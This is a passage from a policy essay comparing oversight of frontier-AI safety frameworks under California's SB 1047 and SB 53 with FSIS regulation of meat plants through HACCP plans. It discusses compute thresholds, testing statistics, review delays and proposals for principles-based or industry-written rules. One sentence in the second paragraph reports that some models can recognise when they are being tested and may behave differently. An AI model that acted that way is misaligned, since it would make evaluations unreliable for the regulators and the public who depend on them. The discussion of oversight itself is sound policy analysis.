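The small number of developers weakens one of the main excuses for not approving company plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer noted that Canada approved fish processors' HACCP plans beforehand while the FDA did not, and thought the FDA's lack of resources explained the difference. Reading eight frameworks takes much less work than reading thousands of HACCP plans. But a rule that covers so few companies can miss some that matter. Lindsey points out that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly 3 percent of SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶, yet beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one benchmark. SB 53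 uses the same threshold.

Bacteria are also much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. FSIS could learn something useful about a plant from 51 birds because it was looking for problems that affected perhaps one bird in five. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Realistic trials may be impossible, because some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. A plant's workers can clean up when they see an inspector, but the *Salmonella* on a chicken does not respond to being sampled. Inspectors of AI therefore need to see how companies use their models from day to day, as well as test results.

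All this is harder with AI because frameworks can change faster than HACCP plans. A meat company must reassess its HACCP plan at least once a year, and a chiller works much as it did the year before. AI developers may revise their frameworks within months, and California lets them publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Coglianese and Lazer reported that two USDA district offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the HACCP plans in their areas. Companies waiting for review either keep an old plan or use a new one that nobody has checked. Even a six-month delay could mean that officials finish reviewing an AI framework after the developer has replaced both the framework and the model.

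### The case for starting with company plans

Company-written plans may nevertheless be the only workable start. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Detailed rules would be easier to enforce but could soon be outdated and encourage box-ticking. FSIS had some of these problems with its old regulations, which fixed cooking times and required approval of blueprints but did little about the bacteria that made people ill.

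Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, so they want regulators and third parties to watch companies closely as they do this, while governments urgently build up expertise. California has adopted the first part of this programme without most of the rest. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The meat audits suggest that this is true of trained specialists but not of inspectors who have only learned to check records.

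Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes starting instead with binding safety rules that the industry writes under government supervision, as parts of the financial industry do. Shared rules would address a weakness of separate frameworks, under which a company that promises more than its rivals may fall behind them. But the companies could also agree on rules that suit them all, so the supervisor would need the power to reject a rule and enough knowledge to use that power.

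The food record raises the most doubt about whether early rules will be tightened later. Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more specific as governments learn. FSIS also meant to tighten its standards over time, but it took 15 years to lower the *Salmonella* limit for broilers, never lowered the one for ground beef, and in 2025 withdrew its plan to make the most dangerous contamination of raw poultry illegal. Once companies had built their businesses around the first version of the rules, every stricter version had to overcome their objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal plan that would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force a review. Nine years is a long time in AI, and a law that expires may not be replaced, but a deadline in the statute is harder to postpone than an agency's promise to revisit its rules.
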